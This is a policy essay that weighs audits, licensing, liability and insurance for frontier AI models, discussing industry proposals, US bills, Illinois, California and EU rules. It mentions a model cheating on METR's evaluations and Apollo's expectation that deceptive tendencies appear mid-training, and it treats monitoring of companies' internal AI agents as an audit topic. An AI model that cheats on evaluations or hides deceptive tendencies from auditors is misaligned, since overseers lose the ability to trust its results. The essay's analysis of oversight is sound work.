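People who think evaluations are too immature for law can point to the evaluators' own results. METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scored cheating. Under a law with a 100-hour limit, the model's legality would have depended on that scoring choice. OpenAI's cutoff for one of its Critical biology tests is based partly on a survey of 14 experts, and a company could easily challenge that basis in court.

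A law based on a poor test might block a safe model, or it might officially certify a dangerous one and reassure customers. Developers would also train their models to pass whatever test the law named, and Congress might take years to replace that test.

IST raised a version of this objection to OpenAI's June blueprint. It found that the most important requirements, including the audits and evaluations of severe risks, depended on methods that didn't exist yet. IST was partly concerned that if a government makes audits compulsory before anyone has agreed how to do them, companies will have to pay for audits that may mean very little.

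Fathom, an organization that promotes independent verification, thinks the law should not prescribe any particular test. The government would set a general standard, license competing verifiers and let them improve their methods. This deals well with outdated tests. But a company that can choose its verifier may pick the most lenient one, as banks did with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. The FRONTIER Act would let the government revoke a verifier's license if the models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected. Since disasters are rare, though, a lenient verifier might keep its license for years.

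The objection that the science is immature is stronger for some legal requirements than for others. A company can publish its test methods and scores even if experts disagree about what they mean, and publication helps experts settle the disagreement. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised without knowing whether they were the best ones. Release approval requires much more, because an official has to decide whether the evidence is good enough and defend that decision in court. Present methods are good enough for publication and audits in many cases, but the objection is serious for release approval, especially if a model's result is close to the limit.

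### Liability instead of approval

Sacks told the developers to "stop pretending you need a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability", according to Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability*. Product liability law makes companies pay for harm their defective products cause. It has advantages over an approval process. Companies don't have to wait for an official's approval, and a startup making a harmless product pays little. The company, which usually knows its model best, decides which tests are worth running and pays if it decides badly.

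The word "supersedes" also reflects a reasonable worry. If an agency approves a model that later causes a disaster, the company will tell the jury that government experts thought it was safe. Victims might find it harder to win than if the agency had never existed. Congress could prevent this by stating that approval is not a defense.

In the earlier example, a $100 million test saved an average of $500 million by cutting the chance of a $50 billion loss by one percentage point. A company that had to pay for the whole loss would choose to test. In general, the test is worth this much to the company:

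value to the company = *r* × *q* × min(*L*, *A*)

Here *r* is the reduction in the chance of the loss, *q* is the chance that the victims win in court, *L* is the size of the loss, and *A* is the most the company can pay. The last term is the smaller of *L* and *A*, since a court can't collect more than the company has.

If the company has only $5 billion, the test is worth at most $50 million to it, so it does better by skipping the test. The test pays for itself only if the company has at least $10 billion. The largest developers may easily have that much. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, according to Kahn, so a $50 billion judgment would probably not bankrupt it. Liability fails to discipline small companies, because they can lose everything they own and still leave most of the damage unpaid. Sacks's remedy is therefore least effective for the companies whose costs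 most worry opponents of regulation.

The second problem is proving that the model made the difference. Suppose a man makes a virus with help from a model, two textbooks and a friend. To win damages from the developer, his victims may have to show that he would have failed without the model. If he ran an open-weight model on his own computer, the developer has no record of what he asked, and he may have removed the model's built-in refusals. If victims win only one such case in ten, even a company with unlimited money values the test at just $50 million.

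Together, the two problems can stop a company from testing even when neither would alone. A company with $20 billion would still test if victims were certain to win, and so would a much richer company if victims had a 40% chance of winning, because in either case the test would be worth $200 million. But if the company has $20 billion and the victims have a 40% chance, the test is worth only $80 million, and the company skips it.

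Liability is a promising remedy for limited, traceable harm like the break-in at Hugging Face, where the victim could find out what had happened and who was responsible. It is a poor remedy for the largest disasters, because many victims may be dead and no payment can make up for the loss.

Insurance could solve part of the problem. If the law required every frontier developer to carry $50 billion of cover, a small company could no longer use bankruptcy to avoid paying for most of the damage it caused, and careful developers would pay lower premiums. However, a commentary in Fortune points out that insurers have no trusted outside evidence with which to price catastrophic AI risk. They would probably want something like an audit before selling a policy, so relying on liability might create demand for the same evaluations that supporters of liability hope not to require.

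Governments can use both liability and testing. Constantin notes that the European Union will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability from December 9, 2026, so victims won't have to prove that the maker was careless. The EU also has its code of practice on testing.

### How far interest explains the positions

Opponents of AI regulation have put money and effort into politics. Leading the Future, which a16z backs, is a *super PAC*, a group that can spend unlimited amounts on American election campaigns. It announced a campaign to defeat Bores after he sponsored the RAISE Act. By then, the bill no longer required third-party audits, but it still banned releasing models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set fines of up to $30 million.

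Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz’s Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026) reports that senior White House officials and Republican congressional aides regularly call a16z before anyone else outside government when considering moves that could affect tech companies' AI plans. This is good evidence that the firm has influence, but it doesn't show that a16z has used its access to oppose testing in particular.

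The companies' positions mostly match their business interests. Rules that slow startups would hurt a16z's investments. Nvidia sells the chips that run AI models, and free models give more organizations a reason to buy those chips. Meta announced a new open-weight model alongside Zuckerberg's essay, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). Social Media Today dismisses the essay as designed to benefit Meta.

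The large developers who favor rules have interests too. A single federal standard would save them from following different laws in every state, and an audit requirement would bind rivals who now test less. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public when OpenAI called for mandatory rules, according to The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). A reputation for responsibility might help them sell shares. The Patriot Post alleges that some of Anthropic's investors also fund groups campaigning for AI regulation.

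Regulatory capture alone doesn't explain the developers' behavior well. If they had always wanted audits as a barrier against startups, they would have had reason to welcome Bores's proposal, but he says the industry refused it. Perhaps their interests changed as they grew, or the events of 2026 changed their minds. Even Sacks has conceded that Anthropic's motives may be ideological. Anthropic didn't sign the open-weights letter, but that doesn't settle the question, because a company might not sign either because it sells closed models or because it fears misuse.

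An argument also isn't wrong just because the person making it has a motive. A roofer who tells a homeowner that her roof leaks will earn money if she believes him. She should be suspicious, but she should still check the attic for water, because the roof may leak even though he wants the job.

The motives behind a claim matter more when outsiders cannot check it. Anyone can compare the cost of an audit with the limits in a bill, so it makes little difference that a16z would profit if the fixed-cost argument succeeded. Zuckerberg's warning that a month's delay could lose the United States its lead depends much more on his judgment, so it matters more that Meta would gain if Congress believed him. The same caution applies when Anthropic or OpenAI describes a danger but withholds the evidence. In both cases, an outsider with access to the company's records could test part of the claim.

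## Rules that would require testing, and what each would settle

Laws that require "independent testing" can be very different. One might require an auditor to visit once a year and publish a summary, while another might bar a model's release until an official approves it. To compare proposals, we need to know who runs the tests, what people have to do, who pays, how long a release can be delayed, which companies the rule covers and what happens after a bad result.

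### Three plans from chief executives

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wants the US government to regulate frontier models much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Qualified outsiders would have to test the models, and the government could block or reverse a release. This power would cover only four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that makes the other three worse. Amodei used to support only disclosure rules because he thought laws written before anyone understood the risks would probably miss them. He now considers the risks clear enough for binding rules.

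In June, Anthropic (2026) published a more detailed version, its *Advanced AI Framework*, which is milder than the comparison with aviation suggests. An airline can't carry passengers in a new type of plane until the FAA certifies it, but the framework wouldn't require a developer to get anyone's approval before releasing a model. The developer would instead publish test results when it released a more capable model, publish a risk report at least every six months, and regularly engage an outside evaluator to review that report.

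The agency could act if required documents were missing, if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or had too little time or access, or if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. It could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. Anthropic presents these powers as options and suggests that lawmakers could begin with a lighter version.

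One optional safeguard would stop the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk. This would protect companies from an official with a grudge. But if an evaluator wrongly cleared a model and the paperwork was in order, the agency would have no grounds to intervene, even if its own scientists disagreed.

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Demis Hassabis proposes a standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that polices American stockbrokers under federal supervision. Its board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. At first, companies would submit models for testing voluntarily. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the United States.

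| Question | Anthropic's framework | Hassabis's standards body |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests? | The developer and at least one independent evaluator, perhaps later a government agency | The body, working with federal agencies, national laboratories and outside auditors |
| Who pays? | Government money or a pooled industry fund are both options | Mostly the industry |
| Which companies? | Those that train a model with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research | Any company whose model scores above set levels on the body's benchmarks, whatever its country and whether the model is open or closed |
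| How long? | "Sufficient time", with no number | Up to 30 days before release |
| What does a bad result trigger? | Fines, a ban on further releases or limits on current models | At first nothing binding, later exclusion from the US market |

A startup that trained a very capable model with little computing power would be exempt from Anthropic's rule but covered by Hassabis's. Hassabis's rule is better at catching dangerous models, but a company can't be sure whether it applies until it has tested the model. The company would also have a reason to test half-heartedly, since a low score would exempt it. Computing power is a cruder measure, but a company can calculate it before training starts.

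Neither plan requires an uplift trial or a minimum amount of expert red teaming. The evaluator in Anthropic's plan would have to judge whether the developer's reasoning is sound, which for now requires people. The body Hassabis proposes could do much of its work with automated benchmarks. He wants it to update them about every three months at first and eventually to write secret tests, which would make it harder for developers to train models to pass them.

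Anthropic's plan answers some objections better than Hassabis's does. The agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, to stop companies from choosing lenient ones. Complying would not make a company immune from lawsuits, which answers David Sacks's worry that approval would displace product liability. The worry about regulatory capture applies more to Hassabis's plan.

Executives discussed Sam Altman's international plan with heads of state at a summit on June 17, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). Two weeks later, Altman proposed a US-led forum that would set standards, analyze models' capabilities and risks, and make the technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules". SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards*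 (2026) notes that enforcement is the open question. Unlike an aircraft, which inspectors can examine, a data center gives outsiders little view of what happens inside.

The forum's main leverage would be access to frontier models, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations*. That gives a country with no frontier developer a good reason to join. China has much less reason because it has its own models, and any country that can download a Chinese open-weight model loses less by staying out. The forum would resolve the objection about Chinese rivals only if China joined. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* recommends accepting the executives' offer, provided governments and civil society help set the standards and the results are enforceable.

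OpenAI's blueprint for American law, also from June, would give outside evaluators less power than Amodei wants the government to have. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the evaluators in OpenAI's plan could not block a release.

### The industry's own standards body

In July, Hassabis hoped to have his standards body running before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). On September 15, OpenAI confirmed that the largest AI companies were working on one, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports. But the version under discussion by late September lacked the federal oversight Hassabis had proposed.

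The White House drafted an executive order to create a public-private regulator. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, says the draft stalled after Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly opposed it. Zuckerberg also reportedly advised President Trump against a standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). The White House then told Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved.

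Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a body tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hope to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the body would set standards for pre-release testing and incident reporting, and certify outside auditors. At the time of the report, nobody had set out its enforcement powers.

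The working group also hadn't decided whether the authority would run tests itself. Some members thought the government's testing center, CAISI, lacked the resources to do all the testing. They expected to leave Meta and many open-weight developers out of the first round of assessments, though a developer could be included later if it had a sufficiently capable model.

The comparison with FINRA is weakest on enforcement. American law requires most stockbrokers to join FINRA, so a broker who objects to its rules can't resign and keep trading. An AI company could leave a purely private authority as soon as it got a bad result. The authority would spare companies the wait for a government license, which addresses the complaint about bureaucracy, but it would strengthen the complaint about large companies writing the rules.

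Its choice of advisers could also create conflicts of interest. 李 lists Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation, as possible scientific advisers, although the group hadn't approached everyone on its list. Both know the subject very well, but if Barnes advised the authority while it was certifying auditors, someone else would have to decide whether METR qualified.

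### Voluntary access and the power to pull a model

The executive order that Trump signed in June asks companies to submit models voluntarily up to 30 days before release. It also gives four agencies, including the National Security Agency and NIST, 60 days to build a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities, according to The Next Web (2026). By then, CAISI had voluntary testing agreements with five developers, as Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports. Meta was the only major developer still without one.

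In early August, officials went over the resulting framework with Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and others but declined to publish it. Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) quotes one critic who objected to "secret, voluntary rules". There may be good reason to hide the test questions, since a developer could train a model on them. It is harder to justify hiding who decides, by what date, and what a company can do if it disagrees.

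Those questions matter because the government has already restricted access to frontier models without a testing law. On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). The department used export controls, which Congress created to keep sensitive technology from foreign rivals. Anthropic withdrew both models, worked with officials to strengthen the models' security, and began restoring access about three weeks later. OpenAI then agreed to offer GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners first.

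After that, a company that received a "voluntary" request for early access had to consider what might happen if it refused, which is why some people describe the arrangement as licensing in practice. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) treats a formal licensing bill as essentially a written version of what the administration already does.

For companies that fear slow officials, informal licensing may be worse than formal licensing. A licensing law normally has published criteria and a way to appeal. Anthropic's customers lost access to models they were already using, with almost no warning, for about as long as the 20-day test that many companies consider too slow. The order showed that the government can act quickly in an emergency, but it set no general standard for the next model.

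The administration went further in early December, when a White House body called the SI Force gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, as Hashim and colleagues report. How much the deadline achieves depends on what the auditors get to see, whether they can publish it, and what happens to a company that gets a bad report.

### Three bills in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on July 23, with support from both parties. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes requirements that increase with the developer's size, from published reports to audits and continuing assessments. Under the July text, licensed verifiers, often called *independent verification organizations*, would continuously assess the largest developers.

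These verifiers could update their methods without a new act of Congress, and sharing the work among them would keep one understaffed office from holding up every model. But companies would still have a reason to choose a lenient verifier.

OpenAI backed the bill in September. Rubio-Licht (2026) writes in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that companies would have to let outside evaluators work inside their development process. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can find flaws but can't change what companies do unless other rules require them to fix those flaws.

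By December 4, Representative Lori Trahan had proposed a revised FRONTIER Act, three House members had published a discussion draft of the competing SAFE AI Act, and Senator Adam Schiff had introduced a third bill, the MONITOR Act. None had become law. Hashim and colleagues report that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up an evaluation program for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, although supporters of the July bill had wanted a uniform national standard. OpenAI's endorsement came before the revision, so it doesn't show that the company supports the new text.

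FRONTIER is the least prescriptive of the three. MONITOR goes furthest, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Requiring approval differs most from allowing a veto when the regulator is slow. Suppose six companies finish models in the same month and the regulator has time to examine two. An approval requirement may delay the other four even if they are safe, while a veto power would let all four be released without an official check, even though one may be dangerous.

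Sacks predicts that approval would create "long queues as AI models wait for testing", according to Kahn. Their length would depend mostly on staffing. If five companies each finish a model every 75 days, the regulator gets about 24 models a year. A team that spends 30 days on each model can handle about 12 a year. Two teams would have no spare capacity, so a queue would form whenever several models arrived together or a test ran late. Three teams would be busy only two thirds of the time, and most waits would be short.

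The queue for testing is a good argument against an underfunded regulator, but a weaker one against licensing a handful of companies. It would be stronger if the law also covered small updates, because the number of tests could rise from 24 a year to hundreds. Congress could limit delays by letting a release go ahead automatically after 30 days unless the regulator objected. That would protect companies from slow officials, but some models would get through because the testers ran out of time.

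### Illinois, California and the European Union

Illinois has gone further than other American states on audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. From January 1, 2028, the law will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission an independent compliance audit every year and publish a summary, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*.

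At OpenAI's recent pace of one major model every 75 days, the company would release about five more before 2028. An annual audit also doesn't delay any particular release. It checks whether a company complies with its obligations, so a company with an undemanding safety framework might pass easily. The revenue limit addresses the objection about startups, and the almost 18 months between signing and the first audits give auditors time to develop better methods.

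In 2021, New York City passed a law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, but the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites evidence that the law's scope was too narrow to change employers' behavior much. Illinois's audits could also be too narrow if auditors mostly confirm that the right documents exist.

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, relies on disclosure. As eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53* explains, a large developer must publish a safety framework and, before releasing a powerful new model, a report summarizing its risk assessments and disclosing whether outsiders took part in testing. A company that used no outside testers can comply by reporting that. The law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Anthropic supported it but warned that this threshold might miss some powerful models, and said developers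 should have to describe their tests in more detail.

Stronger state bills have mostly failed. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the think tank CSIS of state and international rules up to June 2026, finds that the bills that became law were modest and matched what companies already did. Illinois's audit requirement, signed a few days after the comparison's cutoff, is a partial exception.

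The European Union's code of practice comes closest to guaranteeing evaluators what they need. MINT Research notes that companies that sign it must ensure that qualified independent evaluators get adequate access, information and time. Under the code, 20 working days is enough time for most evaluations. Signing is optional, but it is one way for a developer to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. Under the Act, the European Commission can fine developers and order them to restrict or withdraw a model.

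Evaluators may still get less time than the published number. The UK AI Security Institute had a single week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, about two months after the EU published its code. This doesn't prove a breach, since Anthropic's own tests may have taken longer and other evaluators may have had different terms, but it suggests that someone needs to check how much time outside evaluators get.

### How much confidence an audit can give

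A law that requires an audit also has to specify how deep the audit must go. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.

AAL-1 is the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. AAL-2 requires more confidential information and less reliance on the company's word, and it covers risks across the whole company. AAL-3 goes further in the same direction, and at AAL-4 the auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company. The researchers recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading developers. They think AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet feasible.

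The evidence could include the model's internal workings, training records, governance documents, interviews with staff and records of how the company uses its computers. Higher levels of audit require more of it. Suppose a company claims it monitors every AI agent it uses internally. At a low level, an auditor might read the company's description of the monitor and test the monitor on some examples. At a higher level, the auditor might interview engineers and compare their accounts with the logs.

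To rule out deception, the auditor would also need to know that the company hadn't hidden any agents. If the company owned 100,000 AI chips and its logs accounted for the work of only 92,000, the auditor would have to find out what the other 8,000 were doing. She would also need to confirm the total without relying on the company's word.

A recent experiment shows how hard that last step is. AVERI, an auditing research institute, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside a secure computing environment that hid the model's weights from AVERI and AVERI's questions from Google. Both sides had to approve the code before the test ran, but MINT Research reports that AVERI couldn't inspect all of Google's code and that Google's own services helped verify that the environment was secure. The method protected each side's secrets fairly well, but it would be much less useful against a company determined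 to deceive the auditor.

The researchers who proposed the levels also want audit conclusions to expire when the facts behind them change. That can happen within days or weeks, so an annual audit alone would miss a lot. They recommend automatic monitoring of fast-changing systems, new reviews after major releases or incidents, and periodic reviews of things that change more slowly, such as a company's safety culture.

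For quality control, they suggest an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, like the board that has overseen American accounting firms since the scandals of the early 2000s. Miles Brundage, who leads AVERI, has also raised the idea of letting audited companies pay their auditors but not select them. That would remove much of the auditors' incentive to be lenient, as long as whoever selected them was also independent.

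### A minimum period before internal use

Most of these rules concern a model's public release, but a company's own agents can do damage long before that. A stricter rule would set a minimum period of testing before a company could use a new model internally. Anthropic's proposal comes fairly close. Its risk reports would cover substantially riskier models that a company uses only internally, and the agency could object if an evaluator had too little time. But companies could still dispute how long "sufficient time" is. A fixed period, such as 20 days, would be easy to check and would bind every competitor equally.

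A delay before internal use would slow development more than a delay before public release, which needn't grow from one model to the next. Delays before internal use can add up because researchers use each model to help build its successor.

Suppose a new model lets a company's researchers work 25% faster than the old one. If they must wait 20 days to use it, they lose four days, because the new model would have let them finish the same work in 16. After ten models they are 40 days behind. If the new model makes them 80% faster, as Claude Fable 5 did compared with an older model on the single task in METR's pilot, they lose about nine days per model, or about 90 days after ten. A fixed wait therefore delays research more when each new model speeds it up more. People who want slower AI development may count that in the rule's favor.

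The rule would also need an exact definition of internal use. Companies produce many intermediate versions of a model, and even testing a version means running it. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test, so a 20-day test before internal use might have led to the same break-in. Rules for containing tests would have done more to prevent it.

Apollo Research suggests an alternative in which outsiders examine intermediate versions of a model, its training data and the company's response to warning signs during training. According to MINT Research, Apollo expects some deceptive tendencies to appear partway through training and no longer be visible in the final version. Examining the training run could catch them without delaying a release. But it wouldn't let outsiders stop the company from using the model, and it would require access that companies guard closely.

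### Insurance instead of an inspector

Insurers could enforce testing without a government agency if they required an audit before selling a policy. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that governments quickly settle insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from their policies and, when buying AI, require frontier companies to have explicit cover for those risks.

The size of the policy determines how much testing an insurer will demand. In the earlier example, a $100 million test cut the chance of a $50 billion loss by one percentage point. An insurer whose policy pays at most $1 billion would save only $10 million in expected claims, so it wouldn't offer a large enough discount to make the test worthwhile. The policy would have to cover $10 billion for the savings to match the cost of the test.

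Few insurers would want to risk that much on a single company. Developers could share the largest losses, as American nuclear plant operators must under federal law. Each would then have a reason to care how carefully its rivals tested. But they would have to agree on a fair price for covering a kind of disaster that has never happened.

Insurance can also make a company less careful. If the premium doesn't depend on how much the company tests, the company saves money by testing less, and the insurer pays for the damage. To improve testing, insurers would have to inspect their customers and charge careless ones more. Insurance would probably work best for losses common enough to price, such as data theft by an AI agent, and worst for a catastrophe that could bankrupt the insurer too.

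### One model under three schemes

Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue finishes a closed model called Heron in March 2028. Heron has a flaw that nobody inside the company has noticed. If a user asks it a certain sequence of questions, it will help them get dangerous DNA past suppliers' screening. Outside evaluators would need 18 days to find the flaw, the company 10 days to repair it, and the evaluators another 7 to check the repair.

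Under the Illinois law, the company can release Heron immediately. Its next audit is eight months away, and the auditor may check only whether the company followed its own procedures. Under the mandatory stage of Hassabis's plan, Heron can't go on sale until it passes. The evaluators find the flaw on day 18, the company repairs it by day 28, and Heron comes out on day 35.

Under one version of Anthropic's framework, the company releases Heron immediately while an evaluator examines it. The evaluator reports the flaw on day 18, but the company thinks the danger is exaggerated and leaves the model online. The agency obtains a court order on day 40 that takes Heron offline. After the repair and the recheck, Heron returns on day 57.

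| Scheme | First release | Days the public has the flawed model | Days without Heron | Who decides? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit | Day 0 | At least 240, unless someone else finds the flaw | 0 | The company |
| Hassabis's body, mandatory stage | Day 35 | 0 | 35 | The standards body |
| Anthropic's agency, acting through a court | Day 0 | 40 | 17 | A judge, at the agency's request |

In the voluntary stage of Hassabis's plan, the company could ignore the finding and release Heron on day 18. If Heron were an open-weight model, the court order on day 40 would come too late, because people would already have copies.

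Most models won't have a flaw like Heron's, but a mandatory review delays all of them. If one model in 20 has such a flaw, reviewing 20 models adds 20 × 18 = 360 days of waiting and prevents 40 days of exposure. Both schemes need the same 17 days for repairs and rechecking, so those days cancel out. If we ignore false alarms, the mandatory review is better than the court process only when a day of exposure does more than nine times as much harm as a day of waiting. It could easily do that much harm if the flaw lets users get help with a biological weapon, but probably not if it only lets them generate spam, and then a 35-day wait would be hard to justify.
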